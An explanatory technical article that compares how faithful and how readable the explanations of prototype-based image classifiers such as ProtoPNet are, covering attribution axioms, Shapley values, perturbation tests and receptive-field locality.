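# Faithfulness versus interpretability in prototype-based image classifier explanations

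## How does a prototype-based classifier decide, and what does it show the user?

A prototype-based image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to a class by comparing parts of the image with examples from its training data. The best-known design is the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018) and tested on bird species and car models. An ordinary image classifier gives a person little to check beyond its label, but ProtoPNet also outputs a reason, always in the form "this part of the new image looks like that part of a training image." Researchers have since built many variants. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 papers on such part-prototype networks, 42 of them about images.

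Suppose a user gives a prototype-based classifier a photograph of a woodpecker and wants to know why the output was "red-bellied woodpecker". One possible answer is a patch explanation, which shows a box around the bird's head beside a boxed head from a training photograph of the same species, with a similarity score. Another is a pixel attribution, a map that assigns each input pixel a share of that score. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) compares both kinds of explanation on the same bird photographs. ProtoPNet's own maps mostly concentrated on one small spot, while the pixel attributions usually covered the head and body together, along with large portions of the background.

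These answers conflict. If the score depended on the whole bird and some of the scenery, a box around the head leaves out most of what produced the score, and a user who trusts the box will believe something false about the decision. The dense map is closer to the computation, but it is much less clear what a user should conclude from it. Wolf and colleagues concede that their maps are harder to interpret than ProtoPNet's, and they leave to future work how to make an explanation both understandable and faithful. Faithfulness here means how accurately an explanation represents what the model computed. Readability means how well people can understand and use an explanation, which much of the literature calls interpretability.

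### From photograph to class score

ProtoPNet is one of several methods that use case-based reasoning, deciding a new case by its similarity to earlier cases with known outcomes. Chen and colleagues give the example of radiologists, who compare a suspected tumour with typical tumour images. An older machine learning method of this kind is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the most similar images in its training set. The closest forerunner was a network that stored prototypes of whole images as vectors and used an extra component, a decoder, to turn them back into pictures. The decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when the network was used on natural photographs. ProtoPNet stores prototypes of image parts instead, and its training procedure removes the need for a decoder.

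The classifier first passes the image through a backbone, which consists of the convolutional layers of a standard image network such as VGG, ResNet or DenseNet, followed by two small extra layers. Chen and colleagues used 224-by-224-pixel bird photographs from CUB-200-2011, a standard collection covering 200 species. The backbone turns each photograph into a 7-by-7 feature grid. Each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the configuration.

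A prototype is a vector of the same length, stored in the network. Chen and colleagues gave each class ten of them, hence 2,000 for the 200 species. For each prototype p and each cell vector z, the network computes the squared distance d, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. It then converts the distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here ε is a small positive constant that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. Computing this for all 49 cells gives the prototype's similarity map. The network keeps only the highest value in the map, which comes from the cell with the smallest distance because similarity falls as distance grows. Each prototype therefore contributes one number to the decision, and the position of the cell it came from is not used.

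The last layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results for each class. A softmax function then turns the class scores into probabilities.

Suppose there are two species with two prototypes each, ε is negligible, and no weights link either species to the other's prototypes. A smallest squared distance of 0.5 then gives a similarity of log(1.5 / 0.5) = log 3, or about 1.10.

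| Species | Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker A | head | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| Woodpecker A | wing | 1.0 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Woodpecker B | head | 1.5 | 0.51 | 1.1 | 0.56 |
| Woodpecker B | wing | 3.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.29 |

Species A scores 2.01 and species B scores 0.85, which the softmax converts into a probability of about 76% for A. Anyone with the table can redo the sum and see that A's head prototype contributed most. Chen and colleagues compare the model to a scoring sheet in this sense.

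Real scores are higher. In the paper's example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a head prototype with a similarity of 6.499, and the wing matched a wing prototype with 4.392. Solving the formula for distance (again with ε negligible) gives squared distances of roughly 0.0015 and 0.013. The wing's squared distance was about eight times the head's, but its similarity was only about a third lower. The logarithm makes the scores hard to read as degrees of likeness, since a similarity of 6 does not mean twice as alike as a similarity of 3.

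Taking the maximum also discards information. Elhadri and colleagues note that part-prototype networks generally can't count how often a prototype occurs in an image and don't capture how the detected parts relate to one another.

### Training, and where the prototypes come from

Training has three stages, and Chen and colleagues allow for cycling through them more than once.

The first stage of training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together by gradient descent, while the last layer stays fixed. In that layer, each class has a weight of 1 on its own prototypes and −0.5 on all others, so resemblance to another class's prototype counts against the class. The training objective combines the usual misclassification penalty with a cluster cost and a separation cost. For each training image, the cluster cost reduces the distance between the best-matching cell and the nearest prototype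 of the image's own class, while the separation cost increases the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The only labels are species names, with no annotation of parts such as heads or wings, and the parts that emerge are those that help to tell the species apart.

At the end of this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers produced by gradient descent. No image corresponds to it, so there is nothing to show a user. The next stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from the training images of its class. The prototype is then identical to what the backbone computed at one location in one training photograph, so the software can display that photograph and ProtoPNet needs no decoder.

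Overwriting the prototypes could in principle damage the classifier. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the top class leads the runner-up by a large enough margin. With ten prototypes per class, their bound requires a lead of at least 20 × log 2, or about 14 points, which corresponds to odds of around a million to one in the softmax. The theorem doesn't cover less confident predictions, for which projection is justified by the accuracy the network reaches in practice.

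The final stage of training adjusts only the last layer's weights, keeping the backbone and prototypes fixed. A penalty pulls the weights between a class and other classes' prototypes from −0.5 towards zero. This is meant to reduce reasoning of the form "it is this species because it doesn't resemble that one", which Chen and colleagues consider undesirable.

On cropped bird photographs, Chen and colleagues report accuracies between 76.1% and 80.2% for single ProtoPNets, depending on the backbone, compared with 74.6% to 82.3% for the same backbones without prototypes. The largest loss for any one backbone was 3.5 percentage points. The ProtoPNet figures may be inflated, however. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) reports that accuracy on the test images influenced training in the original ProtoPNet code.

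Later designs keep most of this scheme and change parts of it. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree in which each branching point tests for one prototype. This method needed only about 200 prototypes for the 200 bird species. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (Moffett, Willard and colleagues) replaces the distance with a measure of the angle between vectors and finds the network much less sensitive to its training settings. The general definition in *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) is still recognisably the original one, taking the maximum similarity over the grid for each prototype and then forming weighted class scores.

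### How the software draws the box

Projection ties a prototype to a cell in a 7 by 7 grid, but a user needs to see pixels. ProtoPNet uses a separate display procedure to go from grid cells to pixels, and applies it to both the new image and the training image that the prototype is tied to.

The software enlarges the prototype's similarity map, which has 49 values, to the size of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues identify the method as bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the known ones. The software then finds the pixels with the top 5% of values and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses them. In a 224 by 224 image, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a 50 by 50 square. The user sees the patch of the image inside the rectangle.

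This procedure runs after the network has computed the class scores, so it doesn't affect the decision. Raising the cut-off from 5% to 10% would generally enlarge the boxes but leave every similarity and predicted class the same. Chen and colleagues distinguish ProtoPNet from post-hoc methods, which fit an explanation to a finished model, by arguing that ProtoPNet uses its explanations during classification. It does use the similarities and weights this way, but not the box.

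They draw the box there because they reason that the patch corresponding to a prototype should be the one where the prototype's similarity is highest. This assumes that a cell in the upper left of the grid describes the upper left of the photograph. The assumption has some basis, since convolutional layers roughly preserve layout. But each cell also has a receptive field, the set of input pixels that can influence it, and receptive fields grow as layers are added. Carmichael and colleagues calculated that in most of the backbones in use, the average receptive field at the feature grid is the entire image. The smallest average they found, for VGG19, was about 70% of the image. A cell that covers one forty-ninth of the grid can therefore be influenced by nearly every pixel in the photograph. How misleading this makes the box has to be tested by experiment.

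The enlarged map is easy to mistake for a pixel attribution because both appear as coloured overlays on the photograph, but they are calculated differently. The enlarged map interpolates some 50,000 values from 49 measured ones, so its fine gradations carry no information about individual pixels. Carmichael and colleagues suspect that non-experts read the smooth colouring as a per-pixel estimate. A pixel attribution takes a single score, such as the smallest distance to one prototype, and divides the credit for it among the input pixels using the network's actual computation. Wolf and colleagues do this with Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each pixel's contribution over all the orders in which the pixels could be added to the image. Their maps therefore trace the score back through the backbone, the part of the network that the enlargement skips.

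### Three claims in one picture

Someone who reads a patch explanation is likely to believe that these prototypes determined the classification, that the match lies inside the box, and that the match is based on what the two patches visibly share. Some of these beliefs are much better supported than others.

The class score is the sum of each prototype's similarity times its weight, so each prototype's contribution can be reported exactly. The main difficulty is the length of a full explanation. Carmichael and colleagues count 20 items in a ProtoPNet explanation that covers only the predicted class's ten prototypes, with a similarity and a weight for each. Including the prototypes of all the other species raises the count to 4,000. Showing only the ten is a fair summary to the extent that the final stage of training has brought the remaining weights close to zero.

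The location of the match is less certain, because it can mean either a cell in the network's feature grid or a region of the image. The network does identify the winning cell. Which pixels gave that cell its values depends on the backbone, and the display procedure only assumes an answer. When it draws a box around a woodpecker's head, the score may have depended on the head alone or on the whole bird.

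The explanation contains almost nothing about what the match consists of. The similarity score condenses differences across hundreds of vector entries into one number, and those entries have no names. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow matched a head prototype of its own species at 3.954 and a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow at 1.447. These scores show that the network separates the two heads, but not whether it does so by colour, shape or plumage texture. Elhadri and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. They observe that showing several training patches for one prototype helps only up to a point, because users must still work out which feature the patches share.

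## What makes an explanation faithful, and how is that tested?

A box around a woodpecker's head looks like a good reason for the answer "red-bellied woodpecker", because a birdwatcher would check the head too. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and distinguish it from faithfulness. They wrote about text-processing systems, but the distinction applies equally to images.

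An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a classifier with a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, that produces a justification for each decision. The justifications will read well, but nothing guarantees that they describe how the classifier decided. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-sounding reason, will believe that the model used that reason, whereas an absurd reason would have made the judge suspicious.

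Plausibility also differs from readability. A box around a patch of empty sky is easy to read but unconvincing as a reason for naming a bird. If the network did use the sky, that box is the explanation a developer most needs to see. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up to this work, even treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

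Several common ways of checking explanations measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human ratings of explanation quality as evidence of faithfulness, since anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. They also rule out labels that people provide. In one check that uses such labels, people draw a box around the object, and the score is how much of a pixel attribution falls inside it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also credited pixels on the leaf. If the network did use the leaf, the check would penalise an accurate map.

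Better performance by users isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

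### Six axioms

If people can't judge faithfulness by eye, they need a definition they can check another way. One approach is to list properties that any accurate division of credit should have. Wolf and colleagues take six such axioms from earlier work and count an explanation method as faithful only if it satisfies all of them.

The axioms apply to pixel attributions, and most of them rely on a baseline, a reference image that represents the absence of evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for object recognition. The attribution then divides the difference between the actual image's score and the baseline's score among the pixels.

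| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the image and the baseline differ in one pixel and get different scores, that pixel gets some credit. | Turning one pixel on raises the score from 0 to 1, so its credit can't be 0. |
| Completeness | All credits add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score. | The image scores 0.9 and the black image 0.1, so the credits sum to 0.8. |
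| Dummy | A pixel that never affects the score gets no credit. | A network ignores the bottom row of every image, so the bottom row gets 0. |
| Linearity | If a score is a weighted sum of other scores, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps. | A pixel with credit 0.1 for score f and 0.2 for score g gets 0.8 for 2f + 3g. |
| Symmetry | Two pixels with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal credit. | The score is x + y, and both pixels go from 0 to 1, so each gets 1. |
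| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same map. | One network computes 2x and the other x + x, so x gets the same credit in both. |

Some well-known methods fail these requirements. An obvious measure of a pixel's importance is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the pixel changes. Sundararajan and colleagues give a small function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the input is responsible for the whole change in the score. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the gradient method assigns the input no importance and fails sensitivity. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network by its own rules, was designed to divide the full score among the inputs, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that it fails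 implementation invariance.

Linearity is especially useful for part-prototype networks. ProtoPNet's class score is a weighted sum of similarities, so a method that satisfies linearity can compute one map for each prototype's similarity and add the maps, with the same weights, to get the map for the class.

Implementation invariance is more open to dispute. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this kind of requirement to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. They report that the field relies on this assumption, but they don't endorse it. Suppose two part-prototype networks had different prototypes but gave the same class scores for every possible image. The axiom would require identical pixel attributions for those scores, even though the networks compared the image with different examples. This definition of faithfulness covers only the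 relation between the pixels and a score, and ignores the steps between them. An attribution can reflect those steps only if it explains an intermediate quantity, such as the similarity to one prototype.

### Shapley values and a two-pixel example

Shapley values satisfy all six axioms. Let P be the set of all pixels and f(S) the score when the pixels in S keep their real values and all others take their baseline values. The credit for pixel i is

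ψᵢ = Σ over all S not containing i of [ |S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all pixel orderings in which exactly the pixels in S come before pixel i. The second bracket is what pixel i adds to the score when the pixels in S are already in place.

Suppose an image has two pixels, A and B, and the score is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. If A is turned on first, it adds nothing, and B then adds 1. If B is turned on first, A adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each pixel 0.5. The formula gives the same result for A, ½ × 0 for the empty set plus ½ × 1 for the set containing B.

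A map that gives A a credit of 1 and B a credit of 0 also sums to 1, so it passes completeness. It fails symmetry because the two pixels get different credit, although swapping them leaves the score unchanged. It also fails sensitivity, as Wolf and colleagues word it, because B has no credit even though turning it off changes the score. If there were a third pixel, C, that the network ignores, a box around A and C would include a pixel that did nothing and leave out one that was essential. Wolf and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet's enlarged similarity maps break completeness, dummy and sensitivity.

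The Shapley map is also limited, because it doesn't show whether the pixels affect the score jointly or separately. In the original example, removing A reduces the score to zero. If the score were instead half of A plus half of B, removing A would only halve it, yet each pixel would still get a Shapley value of 0.5.

Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for real photographs. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and each additional pixel doubles the number of subsets in the formula. Shapley maps of photographs are therefore approximations, which satisfy the axioms only to the extent that they are close to the exact values.

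### What the axioms leave open

Two methods can satisfy every axiom in the table and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues developed integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the image. They compare it with Shapley values on a score equal to the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs are 0 in the baseline, and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input whose value is 1, because it limits the score, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

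Integrated gradients is provably the only symmetric method among those that follow a single path from baseline to input, but Shapley values average over many paths, so the theorem doesn't cover them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Satisfying the axioms therefore shows that an attribution map is one acceptable way to divide credit for the prediction among the input features.

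The choice of baseline can matter even more. Suppose the score is 1 only if pixel A is white and pixel B is black, as in a crude edge detector, and the image has exactly this pattern. The Shapley values depend on what colour stands for a missing pixel:

| Baseline | Credit for A (white) | Credit for B (black) |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 1 | 0 |
| White | 0 | 1 |

With a black baseline, B already has the right value when it is "missing", so restoring it changes nothing. The same holds for any pixel whose colour equals the baseline's. If a network recognised a bird by its black cap, a Shapley map with a black baseline would give the cap's fully black pixels no credit. All three rows satisfy the axioms, but each divides up the difference between the image and a different reference image, so a reader who doesn't know the baseline can't interpret the map.

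Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) raise a more general objection in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. They prove that, for moderately rich classes of models such as neural networks, any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity can fail to do better than random guessing when people use it to infer how the model behaves. The result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

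A single pixel is enough to show how such inferences go wrong. Let x be its brightness, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and consider three possible scores:

| Score | Credit for the pixel | Score at x = 1 | Score at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3x − 2x² | 1 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 4x − 4x² | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

Completeness requires the credit to equal the score at 1 minus the score at 0. The first two scores therefore give the pixel the same positive credit, but dimming it slightly lowers one score and raises the other. In the last row, the pixel gets no credit, although a small change in its brightness has a clear effect. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as giving meaning to the size and sign of attributions, but they describe only the comparison with the baseline and don't show what would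 happen if the image changed a little.

Shapley maps can still be defended, because each credit in the table correctly describes how the score differs from the baseline's score. The error comes from using the credit to answer another question. A linear model doesn't have this problem, since each input has the same effect everywhere. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, someone who suspects that a woodpecker prototype responds to tree bark would change the bark and see whether the similarity changes.

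### Deleting and restoring pixels

Perturbation tests apply this kind of direct query to a whole explanation. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed a general version for maps of pixel importance in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They wanted an objective measure because people otherwise judge such maps against their own idea of what matters. For example, a map that highlights all of a handwritten 3 may look reasonable without showing what separates the 3 from an 8.

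In a deletion test, the tester removes pixels or small regions in the order that the explanation ranks them, most important first, and records the score after each step. Removal means replacing them with something else, such as random values or a fixed colour. If the explanation has found the pixels that matter, the score should fall quickly. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, summarises the result as the average drop:

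AOPC = average over steps k of [ original score − score after removing the top k ]

Suppose the original score is 10. Removing pixels in the order one map ranks them lowers the score to 4, 2 and 1 over three steps, so the drops are 6, 8 and 9 and the AOPC, their average, is about 7.7. Using another map's ranking lowers the score to 9, 8 and 1, for an AOPC of 4. The same pixels are gone after three steps in both cases, but the first map ranked the important ones higher. Wolf and colleagues use AOPC to compare their Shapley maps with ProtoPNet's own.

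The relevance ordering test works in the opposite direction, by adding pixels. It starts from a completely random image and restores the real pixels one at a time, highest-ranked first. After each step it records the image's similarity to one prototype, so it tests the explanation of a single match, not of the final class. Carmichael and colleagues, who adopted the test from earlier work on prototype visualisation, average the results over 50 random samples and all the prototypes of the relevant class.

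They summarise the curve by the area under it, scaled by the difference between the original similarity and the similarity of the random image, and by the percentage of pixels that the tester must restore to recover the original similarity. If the average receptive field covers a quarter of the image, they expect a faithful map to need at most 25% of the pixels. For a backbone whose receptive field is the whole image, as in most ProtoPNets, that limit is 100%, so every map meets it.

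Unlike the axioms, perturbation tests give graded results. Samek and colleagues compared a gradient method, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation on three large image collections, and relevance propagation performed best. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, each of the three methods breaks an axiom, so a strict axiomatic test rejects them all. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that strict standards usually have this result, because an explanation simplifies the model and will therefore differ from it somewhere, so a counterexample can be found. They call for measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or set of inputs. A counterexample on a tiny artificial network can show that ProtoPNet's maps are not guaranteed to be faithful in general, but an experiment is needed to measure how much they mislead on bird photographs.

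### Why perturbation tests disagree

Deletion and addition tests can give different results for the same explanation. In the example with pixels A, B and the ignored pixel C, the ranking A, B, C has the same AOPC as the ranking A, C, B because deleting A immediately brings the score to 0. When the tester restores pixels instead, the score recovers after two steps with the first ranking, which is correct, and after three with the second. Both tests depend only on the order of the pixels' credit, not the amounts.

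The results can even reverse. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, point out that a prototype for a car tyre will still match when the tester masks one of four tyres. For example, a class score might gain 0.6 if at least one tyre is visible and 0.4 if a headlight is visible. For a photograph with two tyres and one headlight, one explanation might highlight a single tyre and another might highlight the headlight.

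| Highlighted part | Score when only this part remains | Drop when only this part is removed |
|---|---|---|
| One tyre | 0.6 | 0 |
| Headlight | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The tyre is the better explanation if the highlighted part should be enough to support the score, and the headlight is better if the score should depend on that part. Nauta and Seifert recommend removing every patch that closely resembles the prototype. This would solve the problem for the tyres, but the test would then measure the effect of a kind of part rather than the effect of one patch.

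Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study such conflicts in general. They write eight existing measures in a common form that separates which altered inputs a measure uses, how it scores the model's response and how it combines the results. Some measures test whether credits predict changes in the score, some test whether the score depends on the highlighted features, and others test whether those features are enough to keep the score high. They prove that measures of different types can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation should tell its user.

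A user could take ProtoPNet's box to mean that the match would disappear without the boxed pixels, or that those pixels would produce the match by themselves. Deletion tests the first meaning, and addition tests the second. A box that passes one test may still mislead a user who assumed the other meaning.

### Unnatural images, and attempts to repair the tests

A more practical objection is that the altered images, such as a bird with a grey hole where its head was or a few real pixels in a field of random noise, are unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the score may drop simply because the network has never seen such an image. They turned to axioms because no experimental test they could think of could separate errors caused by the altered images, the model and the attribution method.

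Axioms don't avoid the difficulty entirely. Computing Shapley values requires the network's score for images that are part original and part baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these unfamiliar mixtures distort the results. Testing can also be circular. If a researcher computes a Shapley map by replacing pixels with black and then tests it the same way, the map and the test have the same artefacts.

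Nauta and Seifert add that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If an explanation highlights exactly the pixels of a bird, deleting them leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a network might recognise the outline.

One partial remedy is to compare a map's deletion curve with the curve for a random ranking, since both involve damaged images. A map that does no better than random order has failed. But the comparison is imperfect, because random deletion scatters specks over the whole photograph while a good map often removes a connected region, and the two kinds of damage may affect the network differently. Another remedy, ROAR, retrains the network on images with the features removed, so that it is familiar with such images. But this produces a different network, whose behaviour is only indirect evidence about the one the explanation was meant to describe.

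Synthetic images avoid some of these problems. Nauta and Seifert describe an experiment by Yeh and colleagues with images of coloured shapes, only a few of which determined the correct class. The classifier was almost always right, so the researchers could reasonably assume that it used those shapes, and they checked whether the explanations included them. This test doesn't require deleting anything, but it assumes that an accurate classifier uses the intended features. That assumption is safest when the images are simple and contain no other clues to the class, and such images are also the least like photographs of birds.

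Some newer tests limit the effects of unfamiliar images and mask shapes, and Nauta and Seifert urge researchers to adapt them to part-prototype models. Shanklin and colleagues treat this as a separate task from choosing what to measure. More natural replacement pixels can make a deletion score more reliable, but researchers still have to decide whether the explanation of the car should highlight the tyre or the headlight.

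### Faithfulness among the Co-12 properties

Faithfulness is one of several things a user might want from an explanation. The Co-12 framework, which Nauta and Seifert apply to part-prototype models, divides explanation quality into twelve properties.

| Group | Property | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model |
| | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
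| | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations, including across implementations |
| | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | How well it distinguishes this outcome from others |
| | Covariate complexity | How complex the features in it are |
| Presentation | Compactness | How large it is |
| | Composition | How it is organised and displayed |
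| | Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about probability |
| User | Context | How relevant it is to the user |
| | Coherence | How well it agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs |
| | Controllability | How far the user can interact with it |

In Co-12, correctness means faithfulness, and coherence is close to plausibility. Several rows cover readability, mainly compactness, composition and covariate complexity. Some of the terms have different meanings in the axioms. Completeness in Co-12 is how much of the model an explanation covers, while the completeness axiom requires credits to add up to a total. Nauta and Seifert also use "implementation invariance" for whether networks trained from different starting points produce the same explanations, while the axiom applies only to networks with identical outputs.

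On correctness, Nauta and Seifert hold that part-prototype models reason faithfully by design, because they classify with the same prototypes that they use to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg would want this tested, since they regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim to be verified like any other. The disagreement is narrow, because Nauta and Seifert's claim does not cover the step that turns a prototype into a visible patch of an image. They recommend testing that step by deletion, addition and synthetic data.

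## Does the highlighted patch show where the evidence came from?

ProtoPNet's software enlarges a similarity map to 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a 32-by-32 square, and a high value in a cell highlights the pixels in its square. The highlighting is accurate only if the backbone computed the cell's vector mainly from those pixels.

The network's structure does not guarantee that the evidence came from the highlighted patch. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of the layer below, so the region of the image that can affect an output, called its receptive field, grows as layers are stacked. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of three layers with 3 by 3 windows, after which a single output can depend on 7 by 7 pixels. Layers that skip positions widen the field faster, so it covers the whole photograph in most of the backbones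 that Carmichael and colleagues examined.

*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) points out that neither ProtoPNet nor its decision-tree variant, ProtoTree, accounts for the size of the receptive field when drawing patches. ProtoTree sets every cell except the best match to zero before enlarging the similarity map, but this still relies on the assumption that the best match describes the pixels under it. *This actually looks like that* (2024) calls ProtoPNet's explanation unfaithful because the cropped area doesn't correspond to the receptive field.

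This assumption is still common in new work. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) assumes that each grid location corresponds to a small region of the original image, and *OPAL* (2026) relies on the locality of convolutional backbones to locate its prototypes' evidence in the image.

### A network that lights up the wrong corner

Wolf and colleagues prove that the assumption can fail completely. Their example is a network with two convolutional layers and a 3 by 3 input in which only the top-left pixel is on. Both layers use the same 3 by 3 kernel, with a 1 in the top-left position and zeros elsewhere.

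```
Input       After layer 1    After layer 2
1 0 0       0 0 0            0 0
0 0 0       0 1 0            0 1
0 0 0       0 0 0
```

Each layer pads its input with a border of zeros. The kernel then gives each position the value from one step up and to the left, which shifts the pattern one step down and to the right. The first layer therefore moves the lit pixel from the corner to the centre.

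The second layer uses the same kernel but moves it two steps at a time, so it computes only four outputs, from windows centred on the four corners. The bottom-right window has the lit centre at its top left and copies the 1. The other three have the zero border there and copy a 0.

The bottom-right value in this 2 by 2 output is a copy of the input's top-left pixel, and changing any of the other eight pixels has no effect on it. Yet enlarging the output to the size of the input would highlight the bottom right.

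The error in this example is displacement, because the output depends on very little of the image. A large receptive field makes displacement possible, but it also allows a second error, in which a cell depends on many other pixels as well as those beneath it. ProtoPNet's training objective doesn't directly discourage either error. The class score ignores the position of the best match, so it isn't affected by whether information about the head ends up in the cell above the head.

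Wolf and colleagues argue that the enlarged map and the box break three of their six axioms:

| Axiom | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Dummy | Pixels that have no effect can get high values, like the bottom-right pixel in the example. |
| Completeness | The score comes from one cell, but the map assigns values to the whole image, and they don't add up to the score. |
| Sensitivity | The cut-off removes all credit from pixels outside the box, including pixels that affected the score. |

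The completeness failure is large but not very informative. If the best cell has a similarity of 4 and the other 48 have a similarity of 1, the values in the enlarged map add up to about 53,000. Dividing them all by a constant would correct the total without moving the highlighting. The dummy axiom failure matters more to a user, because it means the box may contain nothing the network used.

Wolf and colleagues also object to the logarithm in ProtoPNet's similarity formula, which makes the class score a nonlinear function of the distances. This objection is easier to answer because the class score is still a weighted sum of the similarities, and Chen and colleagues draw their maps from similarities.

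### How local are trained networks?

A defender of the box can reply that Wolf and colleagues chose kernels that would make the box fail. Training is unlikely to produce a network that only shifts its input towards one corner, and trained networks may well roughly preserve where features are in the image.

This reply has theoretical support. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the pixels that could influence a cell from the pixels that have a non-negligible influence, and calls the latter the effective receptive field. It measures a pixel's influence by the gradient of the cell's value with respect to that pixel.

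Pixels near the centre have more influence because more routes lead from them to the cell. In one dimension, with three layers and windows three pixels wide, the numbers of routes from the seven pixels in the field are:

1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical route counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and each corner pixel has one. If all the weights are equal, the central pixel has 49 times the influence of a corner pixel.

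Luo and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, influence in a deep stack of layers approaches a bell curve. The width of this curve, the effective field, grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. With four times as many layers, the full field is about four times as wide but the effective field is only twice as wide.

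They also measured trained networks. In one that labelled the parts of street scenes, the full receptive field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards, or about 7% of the full field's area. Luo and colleagues conclude that a lot of local information survives many convolutional layers. This undercuts Wolf and colleagues' passing inference that locality is lost once each cell's receptive field covers the whole image.

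This defence is only partial, because a circle 150 pixels across would cover about 35% of a 224 by 224 photograph, whereas ProtoPNet draws its box around the top 5% of values. The street-scene network was not a ProtoPNet, so the comparison is only rough. It suggests that the box could be centred in about the right place but leave out much of what the cell depends on.

The bell curve also may not be centred on its cell. In Luo and colleagues' formulas, a kernel with all its weight in one corner produces no spread and shifts the centre further from the cell with each layer, as in the counterexample. Random kernels don't shift the centre on average. Only measurements on actual part-prototype networks can show whether trained kernels do, and how much the distant pixels matter in total.

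### Attacking the pixels outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured spatial misalignment, which they define as the largest change in a prototype's similarity map that altering only the pixels outside the highlighted area could cause. They reasoned that if the highlighted area contains all the evidence for a match, no change outside it should affect the match.

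Finding the true maximum would mean trying every possible alteration, so the benchmark searches for a damaging one. For each test photograph, it selects the prototype with the highest similarity and draws a box around the top 10% of values in the enlarged map. It then calculates which way to change each pixel to lower the prototype's similarity, and slightly changes only the pixels outside the box. It repeats this 40 times, with a limit of 0.01 on each step and 0.4 on the total change.

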